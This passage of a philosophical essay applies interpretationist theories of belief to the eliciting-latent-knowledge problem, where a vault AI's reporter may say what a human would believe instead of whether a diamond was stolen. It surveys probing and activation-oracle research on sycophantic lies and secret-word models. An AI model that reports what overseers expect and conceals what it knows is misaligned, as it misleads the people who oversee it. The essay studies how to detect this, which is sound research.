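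An interpreter who uses computational data must still choose which principles to apply to them. Chalmers finds that most theories of mental content rely on information, on use, or on both. Under an information principle, a state represents what it correlates with under the relevant conditions. Under a use principle, a state represents whatever its effects on later processing and behavior are directed at. Under both principles, the state in which the predictor registers a theft represents a theft, because it correlates with thefts and the predictor uses it to forecast how a thief's tricks will affect the picture.

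The principles of information and use may support different readings of the simulator's "yes". In training, this answer correlated equally well with the diamond's presence and with what a human would say. If we include hidden thefts, it correlates better with what a human would say, so information supports reading "yes" as a claim about the human's answer. But the engineers use the answer to decide whether the diamond is safe. If their behavior is relevant, use supports reading it as a claim about the diamond. An interpretationist has to decide how much each principle counts, and she can't learn this from the network's weights.

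Chalmers is also less attached than Lewis to the ordinary concepts of belief and desire. He expects that they may be too crude for AI systems, and he is willing to replace them with "generalized propositional attitudes", which even a thermostat might have. Lewis would presumably regard this as changing the subject. The change may be useful, but an engineer who shows that a reporter has some generalized attitude toward the diamond hasn't yet shown that it believes the diamond is there.

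### Whether each belief needs its own part

Lewis gives us a reason to hesitate before calling a component that tracks the diamond's position a belief about the diamond. Suppose a piece of paper carries the information that one suburb, Collingwood, is east of another, Fitzroy. If the paper is covered with sentences, we may be able to tear off a scrap that contains only that information. If it is a map, any scrap that shows this will also show something else, such as the shape of the border between them. If minds work like maps, Lewis writes, "You have beliefs the way you have the blues." He thinks common sense leaves open whether they do, and he assigns content first to a person's whole system of beliefs and desires. A predictor might therefore have a belief about the theft even if no separate part of it corresponds to that belief.

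In *The Metaphysics of Representation*, Robert Williams requires more of the inner states. Pautz (2021) describes his account as having several stages, and illustrates it with Sally, an early human without language who sees a ripe tomato and picks it. The account begins with her perception and decision, which get their contents from biological functions. One inner state has the function of being caused by round red things, and another has the function of moving her hand in a certain direction.

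Beliefs and desires come next. Sally believes that p if she is in a distinct inner state that plays the role of a belief, and the interpretation that makes her most reasonable gives that state the content p. We could explain why she picks the tomato by saying that she believes it is a tomato and wants to eat one, or that she believes it is a lump of mud and wants to eat mud. The first explanation makes her more reasonable. Public language comes last and gets its meanings from beliefs through conventions, as in Lewis.

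It would be hard to settle a reporter's perceptions and decisions before its beliefs. If training gives a state the function of doing whatever lowered the loss, that function does not favor either reading of the simulator's "yes", which lowered the loss by matching labels in cases where the labels also matched the diamond. Elliott objects to this order anyway. He discusses Williams's "option-fatalist", who is always certain that the only thing she can do is what she in fact does, so whatever she does is rational. Elliott thinks we can exclude this interpretation of a normal person, because her evidence would not support such odd beliefs, but only if we work out her options and beliefs together. A frozen network with no randomness, however, does have only one possible output for each input. An interpreter who credited it with knowing this could call any answer rational and would learn nothing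 from the answers about what they mean.

Pautz objects that Williams makes belief depend on hidden facts. Williams requires a separate inner state for each basic belief, which lets him deny that Block's lookup-table machine has beliefs. Pautz imagines an early human and a twin who has the same experiences and dispositions. The twin's brain is a connectionist network that does not divide into states matching the early human's beliefs. Williams's account implies that the twin believes nothing, even as he looks at a tomato and reaches for it. If your brain switched between the two designs every hour, you wouldn't notice, and Pautz finds it implausible that you would keep losing and regaining all your beliefs.

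In another of Pautz's examples, your brain's inner symbols for red and green change places throughout your mind for ten seconds. You have the same experiences as before and would say all the same things. Pautz thinks Williams's view might imply that you secretly have badly mistaken beliefs about colors for those ten seconds, which seems wrong. Lewis's two calculators suggest that if the symbols exchange all their causes and effects, an interpreter who looks for the job rather than the symbol will find that nothing has changed, because each symbol now does the other's job.

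These examples make a good case against requiring a separate state for every belief, which helps anyone who thinks a predictor's information about a theft may be spread across the whole network. But they don't show that hidden facts are irrelevant to a reporter. Pautz counts experiences among the surface facts that can determine belief, and his examples are persuasive largely because you would notice no difference. Nobody knows whether a reporter has experiences. If it has none, its surface facts are only its outputs and its dealings with people, and his examples give us no reason to think these are enough to determine what it believes.

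Chalmers groups Dennett with the philosophers who interpret behavior, but Dennett's design stance leaves some room for facts about how a thing is supposed to work. An engineer could combine this stance with the intentional one. If she knows that nothing carries the predictor's information about a theft to the reporter, she can predict that the reporter will say "yes" after a hidden theft, even though a perfectly rational system with all the vault's evidence would know about the theft. We correct our expectations of a friend in the same way when we learn that he is color-blind. Design facts help to select an interpretation by improving its predictions, without requiring any component to have a content of its own.

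### If the circuit decides, what is left to interpret?

If we allow inner facts into the base, interpretation may seem unnecessary. If an engineer can trace the simulator's answer to a circuit that works out what a human would say, charity and the other principles seem to add nothing.

But tracing the causes of an answer doesn't settle its content. Dennett's drinks machine works the same way in Panama as it did in the United States, but the same internal state now means that a different coin has arrived. Similarly, the circuit shows what the simulator's "yes" depends on, but we still have to decide whether that "yes" is a false claim about the diamond or a true one about people.

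The objection does succeed against the principle that an answer always means whatever the circuit behind it tracks. That principle would make the other principles of interpretation redundant. It would also fail Lewis's recognition test, because it would imply that a guard who watches a monitor all night can talk only about the monitor.

### Whether "a model of the human" already assigns content

An interpretation has to start from facts that aren't already about content. "This circuit is a model of the human" is a claim about what the circuit represents, so an engineer who included it among those facts would be assuming part of what she wants to explain.

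She can describe much of what she finds without saying what any of it represents. Let G be a group of units in the predictor whose activity depends on whether a plan leaves the diamond on its pedestal, even when the video looks the same either way. Suppose she changes G's activity while keeping the video and plan the same, and this changes the translator's answer but not the simulator's.

It shows her what the simulator ignores, but not that the simulator uses a model of a human. A person who judges the video reasons from the picture to the diamond, so a circuit that copies her reasoning may go through the same steps as one that makes its own crude estimate of where the diamond is. Perhaps the vault's AI contains a good estimate and a bad one, and the reporter gives the bad one, in which case its "yes" would be about the diamond.

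Other causal facts could make this less plausible. The answer might vary with things that affect the labeler but carry no information about the diamond, such as how tired she is at the end of a shift. The predictor might also use the same circuit to forecast how the guards in the video will react. It would then be more natural to treat the circuit as a model of a person.

The interpreter can reach that conclusion without assuming it. Lewis faces a similar threat of circularity, because common sense describes each mental state partly by its effects on others. He borrows a solution from the philosopher Frank Ramsey. Suppose a theory names three states, L, M and N, and describes how they affect one another. We look for three states that together have all those effects, and define M as the second of the three. An interpreter can similarly propose readings of G, the circuit and the answer all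 at once, and judge how well the combination fits the causal facts. The interpretation that fits best may then include the description "a model of the human", even though the base could not have included it.

### Whether common sense has a view on circuits

Lewis wants the constraints on interpretation to come from common sense, and ordinary people have no opinions about circuits in neural networks. Facts about circuits might therefore seem useless for interpretation on his view, even if they belong in the base.

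The best reply is that common sense does distinguish between saying what is so and saying what the listener expects. A familiar example is the pupil who watches the teacher's face and guesses which answer she wants. Most people would agree, once someone has pointed it out, that his answers are poor evidence of what he thinks, so the distinction passes Lewis's recognition test. It is arguably already on his list, since his manifestation principle makes an exception for speakers with a special reason for deception. The circuit supplies data about whether that exception applies. Similarly, a DNA test can show who a child's father is without changing the concept of a father, which people had long before they knew about DNA.

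So common sense can use facts about circuits without having any principle about them. But this is only limited help to the answer reading. A courtier who tells the king what he wants to hear about the war is still talking about the war. We call him a flatterer because his words have their ordinary meaning and he doesn't believe them. If the simulator is like the courtier, its "yes" means that the diamond is there, and it differs from the translator in sincerity, not content. The anthropologist who writes "she is a witch" is a better model for the answer reading, because she and her readers understand that she is reporting what the village says. But a circuit diagram of the reporter doesn't show that its audience has any such understanding.

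The comparison with the courtier also assumes that he has his own opinion about the war. A system that includes the predictor may have something similar in G, which affects its forecasts whatever the reporter says, but the reporter alone may have nothing like it.

Common sense is less help when the speaker can learn the truth only from the listener's answer. A clerk who phones a colleague to ask about some boxes isn't insincere when he repeats the answer, and a simulator of a fully informed human is in much the same position.

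### What a view must keep to remain interpretationist

A view could admit so many facts about mechanism that it would no longer be a form of interpretationism. Elliott observes that philosophers define interpretivism in many different ways. He grants that Lewis is an interpretivist if the word means only that standards of rationality help to make attitudes what they are, but he sees little value in the label. I think the label is of some use here, because an interpretationist needs to know how many facts about mechanism she can use without giving up her view.

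One test of whether a view is interpretationist is to suppose that we know everything about how a system works inside and what each of its states tracks. The view is interpretationist, however much it draws on facts about mechanism, if we would still need to find the reading that makes the most sense of the system as a whole, and if the system has its beliefs because that reading is the best. If a single inner fact could fix a content no matter how senseless that made the system, the view is not interpretationist, and interpretation is at most a way to discover contents that the inner facts already determine.

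Lewis passes this test because his scheme assigns contents to inner states by how well the whole assignment fits the constraints. Williams passes it for beliefs and desires but not for perceptions, which he thinks get their contents from their functions. Fodor fails it because, as Pautz points out, Fodor agrees with Williams that a belief involves an inner sentence but explains what the sentence means by a causal relation, not by what would make the believer reasonable. Whether Chalmers's project passes depends on which principles someone adds to it. Smithies and colleagues would not count passing as a virtue, since they deny that a believer has to be even minimally rational.

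By this test, an engineer has stopped interpreting the simulator if she says that its "yes" must be about human opinion because the circuit behind it tracks human opinion. She can treat the circuit as evidence of why the system says "yes", but she still has to consider its forecasts, its training and what people do with its answers. She might then conclude that it makes false claims about the diamond, even though the circuit behind those claims tracks only what people would say.

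## What experiments on internal states show about reporters

Nobody has built the SmartVault, but researchers have been collecting the kind of facts about language models that an interpreter would want about the SmartVault's reporters. They use probing to read features from a network's activations, and intervention to change the activations and see what happens to the output.

### Probing and intervention

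A probe is a small model that takes some of a network's activations as input and uses them to make a prediction. It doesn't receive the text the network is processing. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) compare using a probe to judging from a brain scan alone whether someone believes the claim she is thinking about.

Most of the probes described here are linear, meaning they multiply each activation by a weight and add up the results to get a score. For example, if the activations were 5 and 0 and the weights were 0.6 and 0.8, the score would be 3. Training adjusts the weights so that true statements score higher than false ones. Researchers often measure success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect probe gives 1, and a value near 0 means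 that the probe almost always scores false statements higher than true ones.

A successful probe shows that the activations carry some information, but the network may not use it. Similarly, a bookshelf might lean a little in damp weather, so someone could predict rain by measuring the lean, even though nobody in the house does.

Intervention tests whether the network uses the feature. One method reverses the probe's score without changing anything the probe ignores. In the example, if the average score is zero, it replaces the activations 5 and 0 with 1.4 and −4.8, which changes the score from 3 to −3. If the network then treats a true statement as false, it was probably relying on the feature.

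An interpreter can therefore use probes to find correlations and interventions to find causes, but the labels used to train a probe can mislead her. In easy cases, the label "the diamond is there" also matches what a human would answer, so a probe trained on those cases may track that answer rather than the network's belief about the diamond.

### Answering as Alice and as Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic mistakes when the name was "Bob". For example, a model accepts 14 + 25 = 39 when the name is Alice but 14 + 25 = 49 when it is Bob, because Bob's sums have a first digit that is one too high. They made 96 of these "quirky" models by training each of eight language models separately on 12 sets of questions.

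Their main test resembles the engineer's situation in the vault. They trained probes only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. On Alice's questions, the correct answer is also the one the model is about to give, so a probe could have learned to detect either. The best type of probe mostly followed the correct answer, with an AUROC of 0.79 on Bob's hard questions. Probes trained to predict Bob's own answers scored 0.53, and probes trained on correct answers and tested on Alice's hard questions scored 0.87, so the best probe's score was about 75 percent of the way from the lower score to the higher one. When the test questions were not harder than the training questions, the figure was 89 percent.

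In the addition task, the truth was arguably bound to be inside the model, because it has to work out the correct sum before it can get the first digit wrong. A human simulator doesn't need to know where the diamond is, and some of Bob's other mistakes don't depend on the truth either. Asked whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, he only checks for words such as "not" and "never". Asked whether a city is in the Northern Hemisphere, he checks whether it lies east of Greenwich. The same type of probe covered 86 percent of the distance on the sentence questions and 92 percent on the city questions, compared with 81 percent on addition.

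So these models do contain a state that tracks the truth even when they answer as Bob. The evidence that they use this state is weaker. Mallen and colleagues found the most reliable probes in the middle layers, but interventions there had fairly small effects on the answers given as Bob. They suggest this may be because the later layers handle altered activations poorly. Until this is settled, an interpretationist who cares about what a state does has weaker evidence than the probe scores suggest.

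The wording of the questions also matters to an interpreter. Some prompts asked whether Bob thinks that a city is in the Northern Hemisphere. In ordinary English, "yes" is then a true report of Bob's opinion, so the answer reading is correct. Other prompts gave Bob's name but asked whether a statement was factually correct, which makes the same "yes" look like a false claim or a line in a play. For one of the eight models, a simple probe covered 74 percent of the distance with the original wordings and 78 percent with the factual one. The comparison is rough because only some of the original wordings asked what Bob thinks, but it illustrates how the evidence from inside a network can stay much the same while the ordinary meaning of its answers changes.

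Mallen and colleagues also trained a detector to recognize when a model was working in an unusual way. The detector learned the pattern of probe scores across all the layers on Alice's easy questions, then flagged questions where the pattern was different. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95. This works because the model switches from one way of answering to another. A human simulator never switches, because it works out what a person would say on easy questions too. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge that a model might always use a mechanism that doesn't track the truth and gives false answers only where nobody can check, but they left that case to future work.

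### A probe that finds someone's opinion

These probes needed labels. A method called contrast-consistent search tries to do without them by looking for a feature that is consistent in the way that knowledge should be. It takes each question in two versions, one followed by "yes" and the other by "no". If the probe gives these versions probabilities p and q, its loss on that question is

(p + q − 1)² + (the smaller of p and q)².

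The first term penalizes probabilities that don't add up to 1, and the second penalizes indecision. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that this loss is far too easy to minimize. Suppose we toss a coin for each question, and set p = 1 and q = 0 for heads, and p = 0 and q = 1 for tails. The loss is zero, so it gives us no principled reason to prefer the truth to the coin. The same lesson follows from Putnam's argument about consistent theories.

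The theorem doesn't show which feature a probe will find, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments. They gave a language model film reviews and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The probes then did no better than chance at telling good reviews from bad, and many had learned to detect the added word. In a second experiment, they included a randomly chosen opinion from an expert named Alice in the prompt, and the probes predicted Alice's opinion.

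In a third experiment, the prompt described Alice as someone who dislikes capitalism and always gives the wrong topic for texts about companies, but it did not include her opinion of the text in question. The researchers trained 50 probes that differed only in their random starting weights, and almost half gave Alice's wrong answer for texts about companies. Two other unsupervised methods mostly gave the correct topic.

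A language model can better predict what different people will write if it represents what they believe. Farquhar and colleagues expect features that represent other people's beliefs to pass any consistency test that the model's own knowledge passes. An engineer in the vault example who found a feature that passed such a test might therefore have found the beliefs of the human the model was simulating.

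However, she should hesitate before saying so. In a footnote, Farquhar and colleagues point out that the feature in their second experiment might not concern Alice, and might record only whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matches the word at the end of the prompt. The third experiment is harder to explain this way, since the final text came with no opinion to match. That makes it better evidence for an interpretationist, who wants to know whether the description "what Alice thinks" makes sense of how the feature behaves across many cases.

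### Reporters that already work

By 2025, researchers were training language models to answer questions about another model's activations. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes a general-purpose version. An activation oracle is a copy of the model under study, called the target, trained on about a million examples. The researchers run the target on some text, insert its activations into the oracle's prompt, and add a question in English. The training questions cover the target's instructions, yes-or-no matters such as whether a statement is true, and the words that came before or after. The oracle is therefore a working reporter, with the target in the predictor's place.

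Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracle on a model that Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, had trained to give hints about a secret word without stating it. The word appeared in neither the model's training data nor its prompt. They report that the oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method for reading activations. A reporter that simulated a person reading the prompt could have named the word only by luck, so the successes rule out that crude kind of simulator. They don't show what the oracle would do if the target model had correct information about something in the world that its trainers had got wrong.

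Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, doubted that reporters of this kind read much from the target. A reporter might use the activations only to recover the target's input text, and then answer the question itself. This is very close to how the human simulator works. They tested the idea with questions about simple facts, such as a country's currency. A reporter trained to read one model's activations averaged 64 percent accuracy, and so did the same language model when it received the text and no activations. They also trained a separate model to reconstruct the text from the activations, and answers based on that text were about as accurate on most types of question.

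Li and colleagues then taught a reporter facts about invented people that the target had never learned, so a faithful reporter should have scored zero. The reporter scored between 12 and 45 percent, depending on the question. Guessing may explain part of this, since each question had at most ten possible answers, but they conclude that the reporter often drew on its own knowledge.

This experiment distinguishes reading a target from answering independently. It doesn't distinguish answers about the world from answers about what a human would say, and a reporter that ignores the target may still be talking about the world. Suppose someone asks a reporter for Maria Silva's favorite food and it answers "pizza". That could be a claim about Maria or about what the target has learned about her. The two claims differ in truth only if the target is wrong, just as the two readings of the simulator's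 "yes" differ in truth only if a human is wrong. An interpreter of a working oracle can therefore also take its answers to be about the target, which is what people who use oracles usually want to know about.

Later results are somewhat better. Using a version of Li and colleagues' test, Karvonen and colleagues taught target models facts about invented people. Oracles that had never learned those facts recovered about 14 percent of them from open models and 35 percent from Claude Haiku 3.5. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tried to fix the problem through training. They split a model's written reasoning in two and asked an oracle about the second part, giving it only activations from the first. They chose questions that were hard to answer from the text of the first part alone. On a benchmark where guessing scores zero, this change raised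 the average score from 0.244 to 0.310, and all their changes together raised it to 0.435.

Their method penalizes a reporter that merely simulates a reader, as Christiano and colleagues would want. It works because the second half of the reasoning supplies the correct answer. The vault's engineers have no such answer to check against, since nothing that happens later reveals an undetectable theft.

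Bauer and colleagues also found that some oracles answer "No" to almost everything. When asked whether a model was telling a user what he wanted to hear, the original oracle was right only half the time. Yet its probability of answering "Yes" was usually higher when "Yes" was correct, and ranking the cases by this probability gave an AUROC of 0.83. An interpreter who considers only the oracle's final answers would find almost nothing to interpret, but if she also considers its dispositions, she finds that it is sensitive to which answer is correct. Its "No" is therefore poor evidence about the target. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) makes a related distinction between whether a concept is present in the activations and whether an oracle can report it.

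### Reporters trained without human answers

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) presents a method whose main training signal does not use human answers. One language model describes an activation in words, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Training rewards them together for accurate rebuilding. If a predictor's activation carried information about a theft, a description that left it out would presumably make the rebuilt activation less accurate. The reward uses no labels, so it also gives the describing model no reason to copy a labeler's mistakes.

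But the reward doesn't fix what the words mean. If the describing model swapped "guard" and "diamond" in its descriptions and the rebuilding model swapped them back, they would earn the same reward. This is a version of Davidson's reinterpretation of "Rome" that an engineer could program. According to the abstract, the descriptions read as plausible interpretations and become more informative during training, so the models don't seem to invent a private code. This is probably because both are language models, which learned from human text how people use "guard" and "diamond". An interpretationist who thinks that a speaker's community helps determine meaning could use that history as evidence. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an announcement for general readers, describes the method as turning "Claude's thoughts into text". For an interpretationist, whether the activations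 amount to thoughts depends on how well that description fits everything else the model does.

*Split Personality Training* (2026) trains an additional persona inside the model rather than a separate reporter, so the persona has direct access to the model's internal states. This gives an interpreter more behavior to work with, because the persona's answers and the model's other outputs come from one network and she can look for a single interpretation that fits both.

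### Truth probes on unfamiliar statements

A probe is useful in the vault only if it keeps working on inputs unlike its training data. Early truth probes often failed at this. Herrmann and Levinstein recall testing one method on common facts such as "Paris is the capital of France". Its accuracy was over 80 percent, but it fell to between 40 and 60 percent when they added sentences with "not". *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that probes trained on simple statements were nearly perfect on them from the fourth layer, but between the fourth and tenth layers they scored true negated statements as false and false ones as true. In the middle layers the problem disappeared. The early probes can't have been tracking human opinion either, because people understand the word "not". Perhaps they detected whether words such as "Paris" and "France" belong together.

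Results on whether a model has one general feature for truth are mixed. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) concludes that models represent truth differently for different tasks, and that probes usually fail on new ones. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), probes failed to generalize to negated statements on all six topics in Llama-2-7B, a small model, but succeeded on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. These findings are compatible, since a model could represent truth the same way in statements with and without "not" but differently in arithmetic problems and geography questions. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) adds that probes built to sort statements into true and false often confidently misclassify statements that are neither.

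The result most relevant to the simulator is about sycophantic lies, in which a model tells people what they want to hear. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that, in Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on any one of five types of truth worked well on the other four but failed to detect these lies. A probe trained on all the types, including sycophantic lies, did well on every one. A suitable feature therefore exists, but the researchers needed labeled examples of the lies to find it, and the vault's engineers would likewise need labeled examples of hidden thefts. The experiments also suggest that training a raw language model to be a chatbot makes the problem worse, since probes carried over better between sycophancy and other types of truth in the raw models.

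In all these tests, the researchers already knew which statements were true. A feature that tracked the truth would therefore have scored the same as one that tracked what a well-informed person would say. Good out-of-distribution results can rule out that a feature tracks word associations or the opinions of careless readers, but not that it tracks the beliefs of the people who wrote the test.

### Standards for calling a state a belief

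Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for deciding whether an internal state is enough like a belief to be worth calling one. A state can meet each standard to varying degrees. They look inside language models because they think the models' behavior offers too little evidence for the traditional methods. For example, an experimenter can learn how confident a person is by offering her a bet, but this doesn't work with a language model because it can't collect winnings.

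| Standard | What it requires | Would an interpretationist share it? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state marks claims correctly where the model ought to know the answer | Yes, as a version of charity |
| Coherence | The state treats paraphrases and logically related claims consistently | Yes |
| Uniformity | One way of decoding the state works across different subjects | Not as a condition of belief |
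| Use | The model relies on the state to produce its output, in the way that people rely on beliefs | Yes, though the state need not be a separate part |

Herrmann and Levinstein connect accuracy with Davidson's view that an interpreter has to start by assuming that a speaker is mostly right. They note that Lewis's charity is closer to a standard they rejected, which would require only reasonable beliefs. They rejected it for practical reasons, because researchers can test truth more easily than reasonableness and because true beliefs do more to explain why a model succeeds. An interpretationist who follows Lewis would restore the reasonableness standard to allow for cases like the guard and the doctored video.

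An interpretationist would accept the coherence requirement, since Davidson held that isolated attitudes that don't fit together aren't really beliefs, but would object to uniformity. Herrmann and Levinstein grant that uniformity goes against the spirit of theories on which a belief requires no particular inner representation. They include it because researchers want to read off beliefs about subjects for which they have no labels. They also accept that what counts as high uniformity depends on the available techniques. That is sensible for a standard of measurement, but whether a model has a belief can't depend on how good the available probes are.

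Herrmann and Levinstein illustrate use with a model advising someone who is about to walk in the rain. If researchers push the state associated with "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward falsity, and the model then recommends a newspaper, it was probably relying on that state. They add that such tests are hard to interpret because we don't know what the model is trying to achieve. Liars need true beliefs as much as honest speakers do, so use can show that a state affects an answer but not that the answer expresses it.

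The standards can be applied to two states in the vault example. One is the group of units that tracks the diamond even when the video would fool a human. The other is the simulator's circuit for working out what a human would say. Both are accurate in the training cases, and both might be uniform. The second passes the coherence test too, because a sensible person's opinions are coherent enough. The system uses the first to make forecasts and the second to produce answers. After a hidden theft, only the first seems to be accurate still, but this assumes that the second is about the diamond rather than about what a human would say. The standard of accuracy can't be used to decide between these contents, because an engineer has to assign a content to the state before she can score it for accuracy.

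### Experiments that nobody seems to have run

No published experiment appears to have trained a translator and a simulator on the same labels, confirmed which was which, and compared their internal states. The quirky models had different labels for Alice and Bob, and a name in the prompt indicated which to use. Mallen and colleagues describe a study by Fabien Roger and colleagues that comes closer in one respect. It trained probes only on cases where indirect measurements of an outcome were correct, then tested whether the probes could predict the outcome when the measurements were wrong. But nobody had taught those models the correct answers beforehand, so they were less like a predictor that knows more than its overseers than the quirky models were.

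An undetectable theft is also hard to reproduce in an experiment. Researchers can withhold the truth from a probe or a group of labelers, but someone has to know what happened in order to check whether the reporter was right.

It should be easier to test whether a reporter's answers depend on how tired its labelers were. A researcher could include the time of day in every input, find the features that record it, and change them without changing anything about the diamond. Replacing "Alice" with "Bob" in a quirky model's prompt has a similar effect, but the experimenters trained that model to treat the names differently.

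Studying reporters that agree on every possible input would require a different kind of experiment. In a small world such as the Game of Life, a programmer could build both a translator and a simulator of a fully informed human. Probes and interventions would probably distinguish them, since she would know where to look, but she could not measure whether "yes" means something different in each.
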